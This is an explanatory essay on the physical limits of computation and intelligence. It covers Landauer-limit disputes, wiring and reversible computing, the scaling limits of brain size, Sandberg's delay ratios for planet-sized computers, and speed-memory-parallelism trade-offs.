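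In the discussion that followed, Cannell said he had meant only conventional computers, which lose the energy of each bit they erase. He counts brains and all current chips among them. He accepted that he should have said "conventional" every time, and that other kinds of computer could be far more efficient. He still thought the 0.32 eV figure was nonsense as a guide to real machines, because it ignores the wiring and the many intermediate steps inside a multiplier.

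The clarification resolves most of the conflict about the brain but leaves a disagreement about erasing a single bit. Cannell holds that erasing a bit using kT ln 2 of energy would take almost unlimited time and succeed only half the time. DaemonicSigil tested this with a simulation in *time and energy costs to erase a bit*.

The simulation represents a bit as a particle in one of two wells with a wall between them. In Landauer's example, the computer erases the bit by lifting one well until the particle can get over the wall, which takes energy nearly equal to the wall's full height whenever the particle was in that well. DaemonicSigil pointed out that the wall only has to be high while the computer is storing the bit. The improved procedure slowly lowers the wall, lets the particle spread out, and then pushes it gently to one side. All the procedures below had an error rate of one in 10¹⁵.

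| Procedure | Average energy | Time, in units of the particle's jump time |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 0.69 kT | unlimited |
| No wall at any stage | 0.79 kT | 139 |
| Landauer's two wells with a fixed wall | about 20 kT | not given |
| Wall lowered before erasing | 0.81 kT | about 1,200 |

If the model is right, a computer can erase a bit very reliably using only 17% more energy than the theoretical minimum, but it must do so slowly.

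Cannell objected that the simulation leaves out the energy used by whatever raises and lowers the wall. DaemonicSigil replied that the wall moves exactly the same way every time, so moving it creates no information that the computer would later have to erase. Landauer treats the moving potential well the same way in his calculation.

Mike Frank, a specialist whom Cannell had quoted in support, later joined the discussion and explained that his figure of about 1 eV was for conventional designs, which discard the signal's energy. He wrote that more complicated methods can in theory get closer to kT ln 2, but they generally take longer, and most analyses ignore the energy needed to run the controls, which can be substantial. So DaemonicSigil appears to be right that thermodynamics allows reliable, low-energy erasure, and Cannell is right that nobody has a practical machine that achieves it.

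### The contest and the wires

A $250 prize for checking Cannell's claims drew more than a hundred comments. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organiser awarded $150 each to DaemonicSigil, Ege Erdil and Steven Byrnes, with part of the money coming from Cannell. The organiser described himself as a layman and gave the awards for new technical arguments, whether or not they were right. Still, he had been very sympathetic to Cannell's view and became much more sceptical of it, and he thought that modelling a wire as a row of tiles was probably wrong.

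Byrnes had explained why. When a chip raises the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage along the whole wire rises almost at once. No part of the wire holds an old bit that the next signal has to overwrite, so Landauer's argument doesn't apply to each nanometre of wire.

Another participant, spxtr, worked out a counterexample that Erdil had suggested. When a 1-watt signal travels through 100 metres of a certain coaxial cable, 0.094 watts come out and the rest becomes heat. In theory, the cable can carry 160 billion bits a second at that power. The loss is therefore about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the lowest value Cannell thought possible.

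The cable shows that Cannell's figure isn't a law for all wires, but it is much too thick for a chip or a brain, so it doesn't show that either could have better wiring. His figure also agrees well with measurements of real chips, but engineers can explain those measurements by the energy it takes to charge a wire, which they could reduce by lowering the voltage.

### Why both figures for the brain can be right

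Yudkowsky's estimate of six orders of magnitude and Cannell's estimate of one both follow from reasonable calculations, but they use different assumptions. The table compares the brain's 20 watts with the minimum power under each set of assumptions.

| What the minimum assumes | Least power for a brain | How far above it the brain is |
|---|---|---|
| One erased bit for each spike | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts | 70 billion times |
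| 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ digital 8-bit multiplications a second, with free movement of bits | 5 to 50 millionths of a watt | 400,000 to 4 million times |
| The same number of analog multiplications, with Cannell's wires | 0.2 to 2 watts | 10 to 100 times |
| A detailed simulation of every synapse, with one erased bit per FLOP | 3 watts | 7 times |

Yudkowsky's figure of half a million falls within the range in the second row. Cannell argues that Yudkowsky can't have meant this, because someone who allows bits to move without using energy would have no reason to complain about the energy used to pump ions along an axon. Cannell thinks Yudkowsky was claiming that biology wastes energy even by the standards of ordinary computers. That claim would be wrong if Cannell's minimum is correct.

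Whether anyone can build the machine in the second row matters more than what Yudkowsky meant. Cannell calculates that performing 10¹⁵ synaptic operations with a millionth of the brain's energy would leave about 0.06 eV for each, enough to erase only three or four bits. He says only a fully reversible computer could do that. His limit covers the machines that companies know how to build, and his conclusion that AI progress will be gradual depends on that narrower claim.

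### The claim that the brain is 79% efficient

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, put the brain's energy efficiency at up to 79%. This is closer to the thermodynamic limit than any other estimate, and would leave almost no room for improvement.

They get this from a theory that groups of neurons work as "neural spheres", which store information as repeating patterns of electrical activity. They simulated small groups, many with only five or ten neurons, and scaled up to the whole brain. They estimated a maximum of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by treating each spike, or the memory the brain can use in a given time, as equivalent to some number of FLOP. They then estimated that this much computing needs at least 2.37 watts, and divided that by 3 watts, their figure for what the brain spends on computing and communication, to get 79%.

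The 2.37 watts corresponds to 128 erased bits per FLOP, which is how many bits two 64-bit numbers contain. So the calculation appears to treat the brain as a machine that does high-precision arithmetic and throws away both inputs every time. Changing any of the assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

| Assumption changed | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Ma and Guo's other estimate of computing power, 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 22% |
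| All 20 watts instead of 3 | 12% |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 64-bit | 10% |
| Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 0.013% |

The computing power is the weakest of these assumptions. At most 10¹⁵ signals pass through synapses each second, so 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s amounts to more than 6,000 FLOP per signal, while Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. Ma and Guo acknowledge that their architecture isn't well suited to floating-point arithmetic and that the brain needs a different measure.

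They also take the high efficiency as evidence for their theory. But the efficiency depends on the computing power the theory predicts, so it can't confirm the theory. At most, it shows that the prediction is consistent with the Landauer limit.

### How much better chips can get

Davidson and colleagues' figure of 10¹³ FLOP per joule for the best AI chips of 2025 seems to be for very low-precision arithmetic and to include only the chip's own power. On 16-bit numbers, a Blackwell chip performs a little over 10¹² FLOP per joule when its share of the rack's power is included.

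At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, each operation uses as much energy as erasing 30 million bits at the Landauer limit. Davidson and colleagues' theoretical ceiling is three million times higher, which would leave each operation enough energy to erase about 12 bits.

Conventional chips can't get anywhere near the thermodynamic limit. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of present technology could improve roughly 200-fold, to about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule. This estimate accounts for the energy needed to switch transistors and charge wires, and for leakage current.

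Cannell's estimate is lower, at about a factor of ten. He calculated that a 2021 graphics chip used about 100 watts for switching that would take 1 watt with a single electron per transistor. Allowing about ten minimal lengths of wire for each transistor raises the minimum to about 10 watts. This limit applies only to a chip that carries out exactly the same logic, so designers can get below it by changing the logic, as they did when they moved from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones.

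The two estimates also differ on how much more efficient than the brain a chip could be. On Olin-Ammentorp's figures, the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. If each operation is equivalent to one FLOP, a chip at Epoch AI's limit would be about 60 to 600 times more efficient than the brain. Cannell, however, thinks no conventional computer can beat the brain by much more than a factor of ten.

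Precision could explain most of this gap. Epoch AI's limit is for 4-bit numbers, while Cannell assumes 8-bit synapses. Each extra bit of precision doubles the number of levels in an analog signal, which quadruples the number of particles it needs. An 8-bit analog operation therefore takes 256 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. How close the brain is to the limit of conventional hardware depends on how precise its synapses need to be, which nobody has settled.

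Better wires might save a little more energy. One commenter on DaemonicSigil's post cited Berkeley research suggesting that a bit could be sent across a chip as light for about 6,000 eV, whatever the distance. By Cannell's figures for metal wires, light would use less energy at any distance above 0.006 to 0.06 mm. Cannell replied that replacing all wires longer than 0.1 mm might halve a chip's energy use but was unlikely to cut it tenfold.

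For now, thermodynamics has little to do with how much energy AI uses. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, compared two language models trained on the same text, one with 410 million weights and one with a billion. The larger model compressed a billion tokens of text into 450 million fewer bits, and they estimated that it took 4.4 billion joules more to train, a gain of about 0.1 bits per joule. The Landauer limit at room temperature is 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. The 0.1 figure depends on how much text they chose to test, but no reasonable choice would close a gap of 21 orders of magnitude. They attribute the waste to how the models learn and to practical losses such as idle hardware, moving data and cooling.

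### Computing without erasing

A computer could in principle get below the Landauer limit by not erasing anything. According to *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, Charles Bennett began studying in 1973 how to design algorithms with more reversible steps, which would need less energy to run. A step is reversible if the computer can always work out its inputs from its outputs. Takahashi and Hayashi use the example of copying a bit into a blank memory cell. The computer flips the cell if the bit is a 1 and leaves it alone if the bit is a 0. Repeating the step restores the blank cell, so no information is lost and the step needn't release any heat.

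A long calculation uses up blank memory by filling it with intermediate results, and resetting each cell takes kT ln 2 of energy. A comparison that leaves out the energy needed to prepare blank memory therefore makes the computer look more efficient than it is. Bennett's solution was to run the calculation forwards, copy the answer, and then run the calculation backwards to turn the intermediate results into blank memory again. Only the answer then takes up new space. This method takes about twice as many steps and needs extra memory to hold the intermediate results in the meantime.

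The physical machine also has to recover the energy of its signals instead of letting them turn into heat, and it can do this well only if it runs slowly. Correcting an error produces heat too, because it means erasing the wrong value. Cannell expects reversible computers to be larger than a brain and so sensitive to heat and radiation that they would work best somewhere cold, far from the Sun.

DaemonicSigil suggests dividing such a machine into two parts. A cold, reversible processor would do the calculating and send unneeded bits to a separate "radiator", which would erase them at room temperature. Erasing slowly wouldn't delay the processor much, because the builder could add more erasing units to keep up.

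Nobody has built a machine like this, and the leading AI chips of 2026 are all conventional. In 2023, Cannell described almost all work on reversible computing as being done by one researcher, Frank, and some graduate students. Frank is more hopeful, but he writes that engineers still have much to do before they can show that any of these ideas is practical, and that progress depends on many more people working on the problem.

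## What a larger brain costs: wiring, delay, heat and food

If neurons and chips can't get much more efficient, the other way to get more thinking is to build a bigger brain. Human ancestors' brains tripled in size in about 2.5 million years. But as a brain gets bigger, its wiring grows faster than its number of cells, and signals have further to travel.

### Wiring grows faster than the cells it connects

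Beneath the grey matter of the cortex lies white matter, which consists mostly of long axons that link distant areas.

Suppose a brain grew to eight times its volume, with eight times as many neurons, and each neuron kept the same number of long axons of the same thickness. The brain would be twice as wide, so each long axon would be twice as long, and the wiring would take up 8 × 2 = 16 times as much space. In general, the volume of wiring would grow as the number of neurons to the power 4/3.

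Real brains follow a milder version of this rule. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, reported that white matter grows faster than grey matter as brains get bigger. Bush and Allman (2003), in *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex*, measured 45 mammal species and found an exponent of 1.28 for the cortex, so eight times as much grey matter comes with about 14 times as much white matter. Studies of primates give lower exponents. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* found 1.18, or about 12 times as much white matter for the same increase in grey matter, and *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* found 1.10, or about 10 times as much.

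White matter therefore takes up a growing share of the brain as brains get larger. According to *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014), it makes up 9% of the brain in the pygmy marmoset, a tiny monkey, and about 35% in humans. If the trend continued, it would fill about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, roughly twice the human size.

All the measured exponents are below 4/3, which suggests that larger brains economise on long connections. They have to, because connecting every neuron directly to every other quickly becomes impossible as the number of neurons grows. Linking each of 1,000 units to all the others takes 999,000 one-way connections, and doing the same for 2,000 units takes almost four million. Changizi (2001), in *Principles underlying mammalian neocortical scaling*, calculated that the share of other neurons that each neuron connects to falls as the cube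 root of grey matter volume. In a brain with eight times as much grey matter, each neuron connects to half as large a share of the others. A few long connections still keep any two neurons about two steps apart.

The drawbacks of a larger brain also depend on the type of animal. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* disputes that one scaling rule fits all mammals. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* reports that a tenfold increase in cortical neurons came with a 45-fold increase in cortical volume, including white matter, in rodents, but only about a ninefold increase in primates. The primate figure is uncertain, but it suggests that primates can add neurons without their brains growing as much as a rodent's would. For a somewhat larger human brain, the extra wiring would probably be a moderate drawback.

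### Longer distances and thicker axons

A signal travelling at 10 metres a second takes 10 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres of brain. At 100 metres a second, it takes 1 millisecond. In a brain twice as wide, both times double.

Measured delays are closer to the slower speed. *Motor Control and Neural Plasticity through Interhemispheric Interactions* reports that signals take 4 to 50 milliseconds to pass between the two halves of the human brain. *Interhemispheric Transfer Time Asymmetry of Visual Information Depends on Eye Dominance* found average delays of about 9 milliseconds at the centre of the head and 22 milliseconds towards the back in one group of left-handed people.

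A bigger brain could avoid the extra delay if its axons were faster, but faster axons are thicker. In axons with myelin, a fatty insulation, speed is roughly proportional to diameter. To cross a brain twice as wide in the same time, an axon must be twice as thick as well as twice as long, so it takes up 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the space. The brain's volume has also grown eightfold, so it can fit only the same number of long axons unless white matter takes space from everything else. Without myelin the problem is worse, because speed grows only with the square root of diameter. An axon must then be four times as thick to double its speed, and at twice the length it takes up 32 times the space.

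As a compromise, large brains have a few thick, fast axons and many thin, slow ones. Hofman cites estimates that the fastest axons cross the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds, even in large brains.

Making the slow axons thinner would save space, but this option is also limited. An axon's membrane contains channels that open and close at random. One channel opening by chance has little effect in a typical axon, but in a much thinner one, as Castelvecchi explains in *Faster, Smaller, Better*, it would often set off a spike that no other neuron had caused.

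Faisal, White and Laughlin worked out the minimum width of an axon in 2005 by simulating its ion channels. *Axon size matters*, a news item about their work, reports that false spikes become exponentially more frequent as an axon gets thinner. BioNumbers' *Diameters of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear* lists their critical diameter for a mammal's pyramidal cell axon as 0.15 micrometres. They got a similar result for squid axons, which are built differently, so the limit probably doesn't depend much on how an axon is built. A later simulation, *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, found that axons wider than 0.5 micrometres carry spikes reliably.

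The thin axons in the cortex average about 0.3 micrometres across. Evolution could at most halve that diameter, which would cut the axons' volume to a quarter but also slow their signals by about 30% and make them noisier.

### Heat and food

Doubling a brain's width multiplies its heat-producing volume by eight but its surface by only four. Blood carries heat out of the whole volume, so the brain doesn't rely on its surface alone for cooling. Hofman thinks the heart and blood vessels could evolve to serve a bigger brain, and he cites a 1995 analysis by Cochrane and colleagues in which heat and energy supply alone don't limit the brain until it is at least ten times its present size. He also doubts that the birth canal sets the limit, because more of the brain's growth can happen after birth.

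Food may have been a tighter constraint. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, most mammals spend 3 to 4% of their resting energy on the brain, monkeys and apes about 8%, and adult humans 20 to 25%. The share is about 87% in newborn humans.

Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel argued in 2012 that wild primates can't gather enough food to support both a large body and a large number of neurons. Their model rests on three assumptions:

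- **The cost of a neuron is fixed.** Each billion neurons uses about 6 kilocalories a day, whatever the species. A human brain then uses about 516 kilocalories, a little more than the 20-watt figure implies.
- **Bigger animals gather food faster, but not by enough.** Calories gathered per hour grow as body mass to the power 0.526, while the body's needs grow as mass to the power 0.75. An ape twice as heavy as another gathers 1.44 times as much food per hour but needs 1.68 times as much.
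- **The day is short.** Great apes seem unable to keep up much more than eight hours of feeding a day.

On these assumptions, a primate that feeds for eight hours a day can support at most about 53 billion neurons, and only if it weighs about 25 kilograms. A heavier primate can support fewer, which would explain why gorillas have large bodies and fairly small brains. A human living on an ape's diet would have to feed for more than nine hours a day. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel think our ancestors exceeded this limit by cooking, because cooked food yields more energy per hour spent getting and chewing it.

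The first assumption has some support. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* found that the brain's total energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. But this is an average over whole brains, and a brain that added only large cortical neurons might use more energy than the average suggests.

The second is the weak one. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* objects that the exponent of 0.526 comes from only ten primate species, which live mostly on plants and fruit, whereas early humans may have eaten much more meat and fat. The paper recalculates the trade-off by treating calories gathered per hour as independent of body mass. If better food or foraging raised that rate by half, even without fire, six hours of feeding would supply what had taken nine.

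So food probably did limit brain size in the past, but the evidence that cooking lifted this limit is much weaker. Food hardly limits brain size today. A second human brain's worth of neurons would need about 500 kilocalories a day, roughly what a large bar of chocolate contains.

### Specialised areas and divided hemispheres

If distant parts of a large brain can't exchange signals quickly, neurons that work on the same problem benefit from being close together. A specialised area can do most of its processing over short connections and send only the results further. Hofman reports that larger brains have a greater number of distinct cortical areas.

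In 1994, James Ringo and colleagues suggested that the division of labour between the brain's two hemispheres has the same cause. They estimated that an average myelinated fibre takes more than 25 milliseconds to carry a signal between the left and right temporal lobes, the parts of the cortex near the ears. Keeping a calculation on one side would therefore be faster. Four crossings would add more than a tenth of a second, a long delay for someone following speech or dodging a branch.

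If Ringo's idea is right, animals with larger brains should be more asymmetric. Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues (2023), in *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals*, tested this in 28 species using each animal's paw or hand preference. The most direct test was how many animals had no preference, and brain mass had no detectable effect on this. Species with larger brains had more right-handers, as predicted, but fewer left-handers, and Ringo's idea doesn't predict that either side would be favoured. Ocklenburg and colleagues suggest that social animals may benefit from all favouring the same side.

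Paw preference is a crude measure of how a brain divides its work, so this result weakens the idea but doesn't refute it. Some evidence from human brains fits the idea better. *The architecture of functional lateralisation and its relationship to callosal connectivity* found that functions concentrated in one hemisphere go with weaker connections between the two. Delay could have caused that pattern, but so could anything else that makes the hemispheres work independently.

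### Hofman's maximum size

To predict how big a brain like ours could usefully get, Hofman extends the trends for grey and white matter in monkeys, apes and humans to larger brains. In his projection, the cortex and its wiring take up a growing share of the volume. Everything else, including the cerebellum and the brain stem, grows to a maximum of 366 cubic centimetres when the whole brain is about 3,500 cubic centimetres. It then shrinks until, at a whole-brain volume of about 8,750 cubic centimetres, only cortex and wiring would remain.

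He concludes that a human-type brain would reach its greatest processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present size, and that our brains already have about two-thirds of that capacity. If so, the best possible brain of our type would have only about 50% more capacity than ours.

Other models he cites give a similar optimal size. Cochrane and colleagues looked at how fast axons conduct and how densely neurons connect. They found that the optimum is about twice the present volume and that today's brain performs 20 to 30% below the best possible level. John Prothero and John Sundsten considered the folds of the cortex, which narrow as a brain becomes more folded and leave a smaller opening for fibres. In their model, the opening is largest at a brain volume of 2,800 cubic centimetres.

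The agreement is interesting, but Hofman's own figure deserves less confidence than its precision suggests. He extends the trend to brains more than twice as large as any he measured. He uses the volume of the non-cortical parts as a proxy for processing power, but nobody has shown that a brain gets less capable when those parts stop growing. He also assumes a constant design, but accepts that new structures or more specialisation could change the answer. Elephants have working brains of about 4.6 kilograms, well above his maximum, although the layout differs from a primate's.

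The models do support the conclusion that enlarging a human brain without redesigning it would bring smaller and smaller gains, which is a limit on one kind of brain.

### Whether bigger brains are smarter

People with bigger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* collects several estimates of the correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Combining data from more than 8,000 people gave 0.24. Using only healthy adults raised this to 0.31, and using only the better intelligence tests raised it to 0.39. A sample of 18,426 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, gave 0.276. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) is the largest review, covering more than 26,000 people. It also finds a positive correlation,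 though its size has varied a good deal between analyses.

A correlation of 0.276 means that brain volume accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores. For someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average (larger than about 84% of people's), the best guess is an IQ 4 points above average. Brain size may not cause even this difference, because good childhood nutrition, for example, could increase both brain size and IQ. Men's brains are considerably larger than women's on average, but their average intelligence differs very little or not at all.

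Size is an even worse guide across species. In 2014, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, but almost all were in the cerebellum and only 5.6 billion were in the cortex.

This led some researchers to think that the number of neurons in the cortex is what counts. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* says that humans have about 16 billion, more than any other mammal, including whales and dolphins. But in 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated, from tissue samples under the microscope, that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion. The human figure comes from a different method, so the ratio is uncertain, but the difference in method would have to have a very large effect for the whale to have fewer cortical neurons than humans.

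Pilot whales have no mathematics or technology, so if the neuron count is even roughly right, having enough cortical neurons doesn't by itself produce intelligence like ours. The whales may be cleverer than they look, since nobody knows how to give them a fair intelligence test.

### Which limits apply to machines

Every large machine has to deal with wiring, signal delay and heat, because they follow from geometry and the speed of light. Food, birth and ion channels that open by chance have no equivalent in a data centre. Hofman's maximum doesn't apply either, because a machine doesn't have to follow the plan of a primate brain.

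Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, studied these limits by imagining computers the size of planets and solar systems. He measures delay with a ratio:

S = distance ÷ (signal speed × time for one processing step)

It gives the number of steps one part of a system can take while waiting for a signal from another part. For a brain, he uses a distance of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres a second and a step of one millisecond, so S is 0.1 ÷ (100 × 0.001) = 1. The table compares this with a data centre and two of his imaginary computers. The data centre is 300 metres long, and its chips take a billion steps a second and communicate through optical fibre. "Zeus" is a solid ball with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, somewhat bigger than the Earth, and "Uranos" is a swarm of machines surrounding the Sun at the Earth's distance.

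| System | Time for one step | Typical delay | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond | 1 |
| Data centre | 1 nanosecond | 1.5 microseconds | 1,500 |
| Zeus | 1 picosecond | 0.04 seconds | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Uranos | 1 picosecond | 11 minutes | 7 × 10¹⁴ |

If a neuron had to wait as many of its own steps as a processor in Zeus does, it would wait 15 months, and if it had to match a processor in Uranos, it would wait more than 20,000 years.

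A machine with a high S can still react quickly as a whole. In a later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg puts delays in the human brain at between a few milliseconds and 100 milliseconds. A signal crosses Zeus in 40 milliseconds, so the whole machine could react about as quickly as a person, but it couldn't do any job in which distant parts need each other's results at every step. A machine spread over the Earth would also have delays within the brain's range, since light in a fibre takes about 100 milliseconds to go halfway round the world.

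Sandberg's solution, which brains also seem to use, is for small units to do most of the processing locally and quickly while slower, higher levels combine their results. He estimates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could stretch over 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it down. The same mind running a thousand times faster would have to fit within 30 kilometres.

Sandberg gives each processor in Zeus about 100 links, only 1% of them long, but the long links still take up 2,200 times as much space as the processors. The best arrangement he found puts all the processors in a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface and fills the interior with cables, much like a cortex over white matter. Making the ball twice as wide would allow eight times as many processors but need 16 times as much cable, so cable grows as the 4/3 power of the number of processors, as in the simple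 brain above.

Packing the parts closer together shortens the delays but leaves less surface for cooling. A brain produces about 14,000 watts of heat per cubic metre. By Sandberg's formula, a solid ball that produced heat at that rate and could lose it only by radiation into space would reach 1,000 kelvin at its surface with a radius of just 12 metres. That ball would have the volume of about five million brains, but brain tissue could not survive the temperature. Pumping coolant through the interior, as the body does with blood, allows a much bigger machine, but the pipes take up space and the machine must still release the heat into its surroundings.

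Zeus runs at 4 kelvin and can get rid of only 10 billion watts of heat, about ten times what the largest AI data centre of 2026 draws, so it uses reversible computing, which produces almost no heat. Uranos has far more surface to shed heat from and gets its energy from the Sun. By Sandberg's figures, it could erase about 30 trillion times as many bits a second as Zeus, but signals between its parts would take 11 minutes.

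## Whether parallelism, speed and flexibility trade off

A person can walk, talk and watch for traffic at the same time, but can't do two sums at once. The brain's billions of neurons work in parallel, but each is about a million times slower than a transistor. One explanation is that the brain's strengths require these weaknesses, and that any machine with similar strengths would have similar weaknesses.

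Parallelism is the number of operations a thinking system can do at once, speed is how quickly it completes each step, and flexibility is the range of tasks it can learn or switch between. The hypothesis is that in a well-designed system with a fixed supply of energy and materials, improving any one of these makes at least one of the others worse. If the brain already does as well as its supplies allow, no machine with the same supplies could beat it on all three.

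A trade-off that comes from a fixed supply limits intelligence only if nobody can increase that supply, or if increasing it doesn't help. Similarly, a family on a fixed income that spends more on rent has less left for food, but after a pay rise it can spend more on both.

People who make this argument often run together four separate claims:

- **Speed against memory.** At a fixed power, a system that uses more memory has to run more slowly.
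- **Parallelism against delay.** Adding processors shortens a job only up to a point, and serving more requests at once makes each one slower.
- **Flexibility against efficiency.** A machine that can run any program uses more energy than one that does a single job.
- **Fast learning against multitasking.** A network that learns quickly by reusing what it knows can't do many tasks at the same time.

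These claims also have different kinds of support. A theorem holds for anything that meets its assumptions, and a physical limit holds for anything made of matter. An engineering regularity has held for the machines people have built so far, but a new design can break it.

### Speed against memory

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the brain is slow because speed takes power. The brain's low voltages don't explain it, since by his estimate a digital circuit at those voltages could still switch a thousand times faster than a neuron. But an ordinary device uses some energy each time it reads a stored value, so its power is at least

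number of synapses × uses of each synapse per second × energy per use.

At a fixed power, the device's memory size multiplied by its speed has an upper limit. For example, if the device has 10 watts and each use of a synapse takes 10⁻¹⁴ joules, it can use its synapses 10¹⁵ times a second in total. It could have 10¹⁵ synapses and use each one once a second, or a billion synapses and use each one a million times a second.

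Cannell's example is an artificial device that works like a brain, with synapses that store values and compute with them. At the brain's top rate of about a thousand steps a second (one kilohertz), it would run on 10 watts. The table also shows how long each version would take to do as much thinking as a person does in a year.

| Steps per second | Power | Time for a year of human thinking | Energy for that year |
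|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand (1 kilohertz) | 10 watts | 1 year | 88 kilowatt-hours |
| A million (1 megahertz) | 10 kilowatts | 8.8 hours | 88 kilowatt-hours |
| A billion (1 gigahertz) | 10 megawatts | 32 seconds | 88 kilowatt-hours |

The faster devices need more power but use no more energy for the same amount of thinking. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a year's worth of thought costs about $9 at any of the three speeds. The ceiling therefore limits how fast a device can think on a given power supply, but doesn't affect how well it can think.

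Ten megawatts is far too much power for an animal, but it is about 1% of what the largest AI data centre draws. A commenter on Cannell's post made this point by comparing birds with planes. Birds fly a long way on few calories, but a plane that burns far more fuel gets from New York to London much sooner, and fuel is cheap. Cannell replied that electricity isn't free, but he agreed that energy probably wouldn't tightly constrain the first human-level systems. He expected it to become a larger share of the cost later. He had estimated that about 1,000 graphics chips from 2021 could hold one brain-sized network and run 1,000 copies of it on roughly a megawatt, with power and cooling costing about $2,000 a year per copy.

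Heat is a more serious problem than money. A gigahertz device the size of a brain would have to get rid of 10 megawatts, and if it could only radiate the heat away, its surface would be hotter than the Sun's. An engineer would have to spread the device over a larger area. Cannell puts the heat per square metre of the megahertz device close to that of a 2021 graphics chip. At the same heat density, the gigahertz device would need a thousand times the area, or about 10 square metres by his figures. Light in an optical fibre takes 16 nanoseconds to cross a square of that size, so a processor at one edge would wait 16 steps for a signal from the other. Delays in real data centres are longer because they are much less compact. But if most of the processing is local, the delay cancels little of a millionfold gain in speed.

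The ceiling also assumes that the device uses all its memory at every step, which the brain doesn't do. At Carlsmith's rate of 0.1 to 1 spike a second, no more than one synapse in a thousand receives a spike in any millisecond. Sparse language models also use only part of their memory at each step. Kimi K2 reads only about 3% of its trillion weights for each token, so it can store about 30 times as much as a model that reads the same amount per token but uses all its weights. Power limits how much memory a system can read each second, but the system can store much more than that, as long as it can find the parts it needs.

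Cannell thinks that a large, slow memory is better than a small, fast one because a learner has to store its experiences. He estimates that a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits in a lifetime, from ten billion glances compressed to 100,000 bits each. He also estimates that 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses store about 5 bits each, or 10¹⁵ bits in total, and he doubts that the match is a coincidence. It could easily be one, because the first figure depends on how much he assumes the brain compresses each glance, and Landauer's memory tests suggest that people can recall only about a millionth of 10¹⁵ bits.

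For conventional machines, then, the claim has a real physical basis, because every memory read uses energy. This explains well why an animal living on scarce food has a big, slow brain, but a company with a power station has enough energy to run a memory that is both big and fast.

### Parallelism against delay

Doing many things at once is the main way to get a lot of computing out of a small space. Cannell calculates that a perfectly dense computer 10 centimetres square could do only a few billion operations a second if it did them one after another. A fully parallel computer of the same size could in principle do about 10¹⁶ times as many. But some jobs contain steps that have to wait for earlier ones.

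The computer designer Gene Amdahl drew attention to this in 1967. If a share p of a job can be divided among n processors and the rest has to run in sequence, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n).

Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours, and 95 of those hours are work that several processors can share.

| Processors | Sequential part | Shared part | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
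| 1 | 5 hours | 95 hours | 100 hours | 1 |
| 10 | 5 hours | 9.5 hours | 14.5 hours | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5 hours | 57 minutes | 5.95 hours | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 5 hours | 6 minutes | 5.1 hours | 19.6 |
| A million | 5 hours | under a second | 5 hours | 20 |

Going from 1,000 processors to a million saves less than six minutes. Amdahl's law is a theorem, so no invention will get round it, but it applies only to a fixed job with a fixed sequential part. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with bigger machines usually take on bigger jobs. If the sequential part stays at 5 hours and 1,000 processors share the rest of the work for 95 hours, they finish in 100 hours a job that would take one processor almost 11 years. Faster processors or a better method can also shorten the sequential part.

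The brain uses very few sequential steps. People take between a tenth of a second and a second to recognise objects and make other fairly complex judgements. Each step takes a group of neurons about 10 milliseconds, so there is time for only a dozen to a hundred steps. Cannell infers that the brain's methods use close to the fewest steps possible, and that no ordinary machine with the same clock speed could think much faster.

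That may be true, but a machine doesn't have to run at the brain's clock speed or use methods with few steps. Another commenter on his post imagined an image-recognition method that needs far fewer operations than the brain's but has to do a thousand of them in sequence. At 10 milliseconds a step, this would take 10 seconds, which is much too long for an animal that might be looking at a predator, so evolution would never have kept it. A chip that took a nanosecond a step would finish in a microsecond. Chips can use serial methods like this as well as highly parallel ones.

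Language models have a large sequential part because each token depends on the ones before it. An H100 with its memory full of weights generates 40 tokens a second, so a 10,000-token chain of reasoning takes a little over four minutes. A hundred such chips can try a hundred chains in that time, and one may succeed where another fails, but no chain finishes sooner. Dividing the model among several chips does speed up each token, until the time the chips spend exchanging results cancels the gain.

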